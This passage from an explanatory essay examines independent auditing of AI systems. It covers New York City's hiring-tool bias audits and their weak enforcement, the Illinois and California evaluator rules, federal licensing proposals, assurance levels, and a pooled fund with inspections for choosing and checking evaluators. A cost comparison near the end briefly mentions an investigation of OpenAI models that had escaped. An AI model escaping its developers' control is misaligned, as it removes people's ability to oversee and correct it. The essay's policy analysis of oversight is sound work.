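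When employers withheld audit reports, the auditors had done the audits and told the employers what they found. More independence for the auditors would not have helped the public in those cases, because the law left publication to the employers.

### Why the audits revealed so little

Many published audits were also poor evidence about the tools. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and that some auditors had generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so an audit based on them will tend to find no bias even if the tool is biased.

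Most of the other reports used real records, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for more than half of the applicants.

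The department's example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, and including them could change the results considerably. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected them all instead, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, 66%, and the impact ratio for white applicants would fall to 0.79.

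Those are extreme assumptions. Under similar ones, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The second figure is more realistic, but it still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that appear to clear a tool.

The audits' basic calculation is the impact ratio, which can't be more than 1 under the city's definition because it compares each group with the most selected one. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had interpreted the definition differently.

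Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools, including some for which it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, so they may have been inclined to look for faults. They published their data and code, so anyone can check the figures.

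### The state's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city mostly waited for complaints, which were hard to make. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits.)

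The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These 32 companies had at least published something. The comparison tells us nothing about employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

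The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 possible violations the Comptroller had identified, so it is unclear how many of them were real.

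### Three separate failures

| Failure in New York | Evidence | Would stricter rules on auditors' ties fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak independence | Employers choose and pay their auditors; the Comptroller's potential violations included auditor independence | Partly |
| Thin audits | Random test data, missing information about applicants, and a median score that may not match how employers use the tool | No |
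| Weak enforcement | Employers decide whether the law covers them; misdirected complaints; one problem found where the Comptroller found at least 17 | No |

There is much more evidence for the second and third failures than for the first. An auditor with no ties to anyone could follow the rules exactly and still produce a report with little information about how an employer's tool treats applicants.

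Independence may matter more for audits of leading AI models than for New York City's audits. Dividing one selection rate by another gives an auditor few opportunities for bias, apart from the choice of data. Deciding whether a developer's safety measures are adequate gives an auditor many more.

### Illinois

In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a much more detailed audit requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year.

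Under the Act, a developer cannot hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the results. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. This would matter for a firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays for evaluations and which is also a major Anthropic customer.

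The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. It has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act provides no arbiter for disagreements about which materials are necessary.

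The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. A developer could set a lenient threshold for what counts as dangerous, follow it and get a clean report. The auditor does have to assess the company's internal controls in detail and disclose its own methods, staff and conflicts of interest. A good auditor could therefore report much more than New York's auditors do, but the Act doesn't require it to test a model.

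The developer publishes the report and may first redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow. This requirement is weaker than the right METR and others have negotiated, which lets the evaluator tell readers that a redaction affected its conclusions. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted report, although another clause implies that they may sometimes obtain a full one.

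The Act creates no body to inspect the auditors' work. Its fines, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers, so an auditor that did almost nothing would mainly risk its reputation.

### California and other states

California lawmakers chose to regulate AI evaluators without requiring anyone to hire one. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and how it assesses risk and manages conflicts of interest. Designated evaluators may charge "reasonable market rates", but again their fees may not depend on the results.

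The agency also has to consider whether the evaluator has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A strict reading of this criterion could disqualify evaluators who work inside AI companies, who have the best access but depend on the developer's offices, accounts and internal systems. The agency will presumably have to distinguish between using a developer's systems, which a thorough assessment may require, and being unable to survive without the developer's cooperation.

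California can suspend or remove an evaluator for breaking professional standards, misrepresenting facts in a report, keeping poor records or behaving in a way that casts doubt on its competence. Evaluators must report yearly on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require routine inspections, so the state may learn of bad work only if someone complains. New York City's experience suggests that relying on complaints is a weak way to find problems.

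According to CIO Dive, a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with its own standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors must register by 2029.

Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot with up to five approved evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient evaluator.

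### The three laws compared

| | Kind of test | New York City | Illinois | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership and funding** | Structure | No financial interest in the employer or vendor | No financial interest either way; fee can't depend on results | Market-rate fee that can't depend on results; no operational dependence |
| **Choice of evaluator** | Structure | Employer chooses | Developer chooses | Assessed company can choose |
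| **Access** | Structure | Records of past use, or test data | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No requirement |
| **Publication** | Structure | Employer posts a summary | Developer posts the report, with redactions | No requirement to publish findings |
| **Competence** | Substance | No requirement | "Demonstrated competence" | State considers expertise and methods |
| **Later checking of the work** | Substance | No routine checks | No requirement | State can suspend an evaluator, but no routine inspections |

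All three laws restrict the evaluator's financial interests or fees, but they let the evaluated company choose its evaluator. Factories in Gujarat could shop for a lenient pollution auditor under the old system because they also chose their own.

The last row of the table is almost empty. A skilled evaluator can still do careless work, and only a later check of the work itself would reveal that. None of these laws provides for regular checks. The new AI laws have adopted a version of the independence rules for financial auditors, but they have not provided for inspectors like those who check financial auditors' work.

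### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals from 2026 would add government licensing of evaluators. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have federally licensed evaluators audit developers twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in July, also calls for assessments every six months, by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. Both focus on catastrophic risks.

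A government that licenses evaluators can revoke the licence of a bad one. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the June draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they were guilty of wilful misconduct. This might persuade more organisations to become evaluators. It would also remove a reason to be careful, since the risk of being sued is one likely reason financial auditors stay candid about clients that are close to failure.

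### AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how much an audit could have established. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this:

| Level | What it means | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; the auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | Now, as a baseline for all leading AI developers |
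| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risk across the company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors cannot yet reliably catch a developer determined to deceive them, so a clean report today does not rule out deception.

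The assurance levels would make reports easier to compare. METR disclosed that its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances, but a reader had to go through a long document to learn this. A low assurance level on the first page would have made the main point clear immediately.

A level describes how much an auditor could check, not how well it checked. Two auditors might both work at level 2, but one might find 80% of serious flaws and the other 30%. Tests with deliberately planted flaws could reveal that difference.

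Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. A report on a model's safeguards, for example, would lapse when the developer replaced them. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, which would subject their own organisations' work to inspection.

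### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Under their proposal:

1. The law makes AI companies pay fees into a common fund, with larger fees for more complex assessments.
2. Evaluators apply for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how.
3. The fund's administrator compares the plans on technical quality, expertise and security, and considers price only among those that are good enough.
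4. The company can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its skills, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays the evaluator as it completes each stage of the work, whatever it finds.

The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward evaluators for favourable ones. Part of the money would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

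There are precedents for collecting the money. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Voluntary arrangements are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that hears appeals against its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

An earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have the Frontier Model Forum start a similar fund with money from its founding members. Companies could set this up without waiting for a law. But the Forum is an industry body, so the companies would still collectively influence who evaluates them. An evaluator might be safe if one company disliked it, but would not be if they all did.

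### Inspecting the evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate oversight body to inspect evaluators' work. It would examine some evaluations at random, along with those that have the most serious consequences and those that prompt credible complaints. If it found unsupported conclusions, the evaluator would have to do more analysis or testing at its own expense. Good inspection results would help an evaluator win new work, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting any.

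Random checks are a weak deterrent when there are few evaluations. If the body inspects one evaluation in five, an evaluator that completes ten a year has an 89% chance of at least one inspection, but one that completes three has only a 49% chance. Few companies are large enough to come under the Illinois law, so an inspector there could probably examine every audit.

The fund and the inspections together would resemble the full reform tested in Gujarat. American lawmakers could easily adopt only the fund, much as Gujarat later kept random assignment without the planned checks. A fund needs a fee schedule and a selection committee, while inspections need experts who are already scarce.

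The oversight body would have a lot of power over evaluators' income, so evaluators might try to please it instead of the developers. The body's own independence would then matter, as the argument over recent inspections of financial auditors shows. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body from political changes, and would bar it from carrying out evaluations itself.

### Objections and replies

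**There are too few qualified evaluators.** Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff. Strict rules on ties would shrink it further, and a fund can't offer much choice if only two organisations can do the job. Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, letting specialists team up under one accountable leader, and using part of the fund to help new organisations start. These measures would help, but they will take years. Until then, it may be better to disclose minor ties than to disqualify someone whose skills are hard to replace. This doesn't apply to shares in the developer, because an evaluator can sell them.

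The cost of audits should be manageable for companies as large as those the Illinois law covers. The investigation of OpenAI's escaped models used about $400,000 of computing, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which that law starts to apply. Staff time and any delay to a release would add to the cost. Under the pooled fund, companies, not taxpayers, would pay in proportion to the work required. The burden could be heavier for smaller companies that only use AI, and Kalkar and colleagues would not require an independent evaluation of every tool.

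**Rules are too slow for AI.** New York City passed its law in 2021, then went through two rounds of rule-making and two delays before the law took effect. Leading AI companies release a model about every two months, so a yearly audit can easily be out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

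It also helps to keep rules that date quickly out of statute. A ban on auditors owning shares in the company under review can safely go into a statute, because it will make as much sense in ten years as it does now. Test methods need frequent revision, so they belong in standards that an expert body can change. New York wrote a particular calculation into its rules, and its auditors have done little beyond it.

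**Audits can create false confidence.** A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have treated with caution. The vendor that announced its tool was free of bias is an example. Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement for each evaluation of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. California's law has a more modest safeguard, a notice that the state's criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

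Careful wording may not be enough, because New York's employers had to publish the figures and some companies exaggerated them anyway. Illinois goes further by fining large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they have followed their safety frameworks. That could deter a developer from claiming more than its audit supports, if someone compares its claims with the audit. The Comptroller's staff made that kind of comparison in New York, and they found far more than the agency responsible for enforcing the law did.
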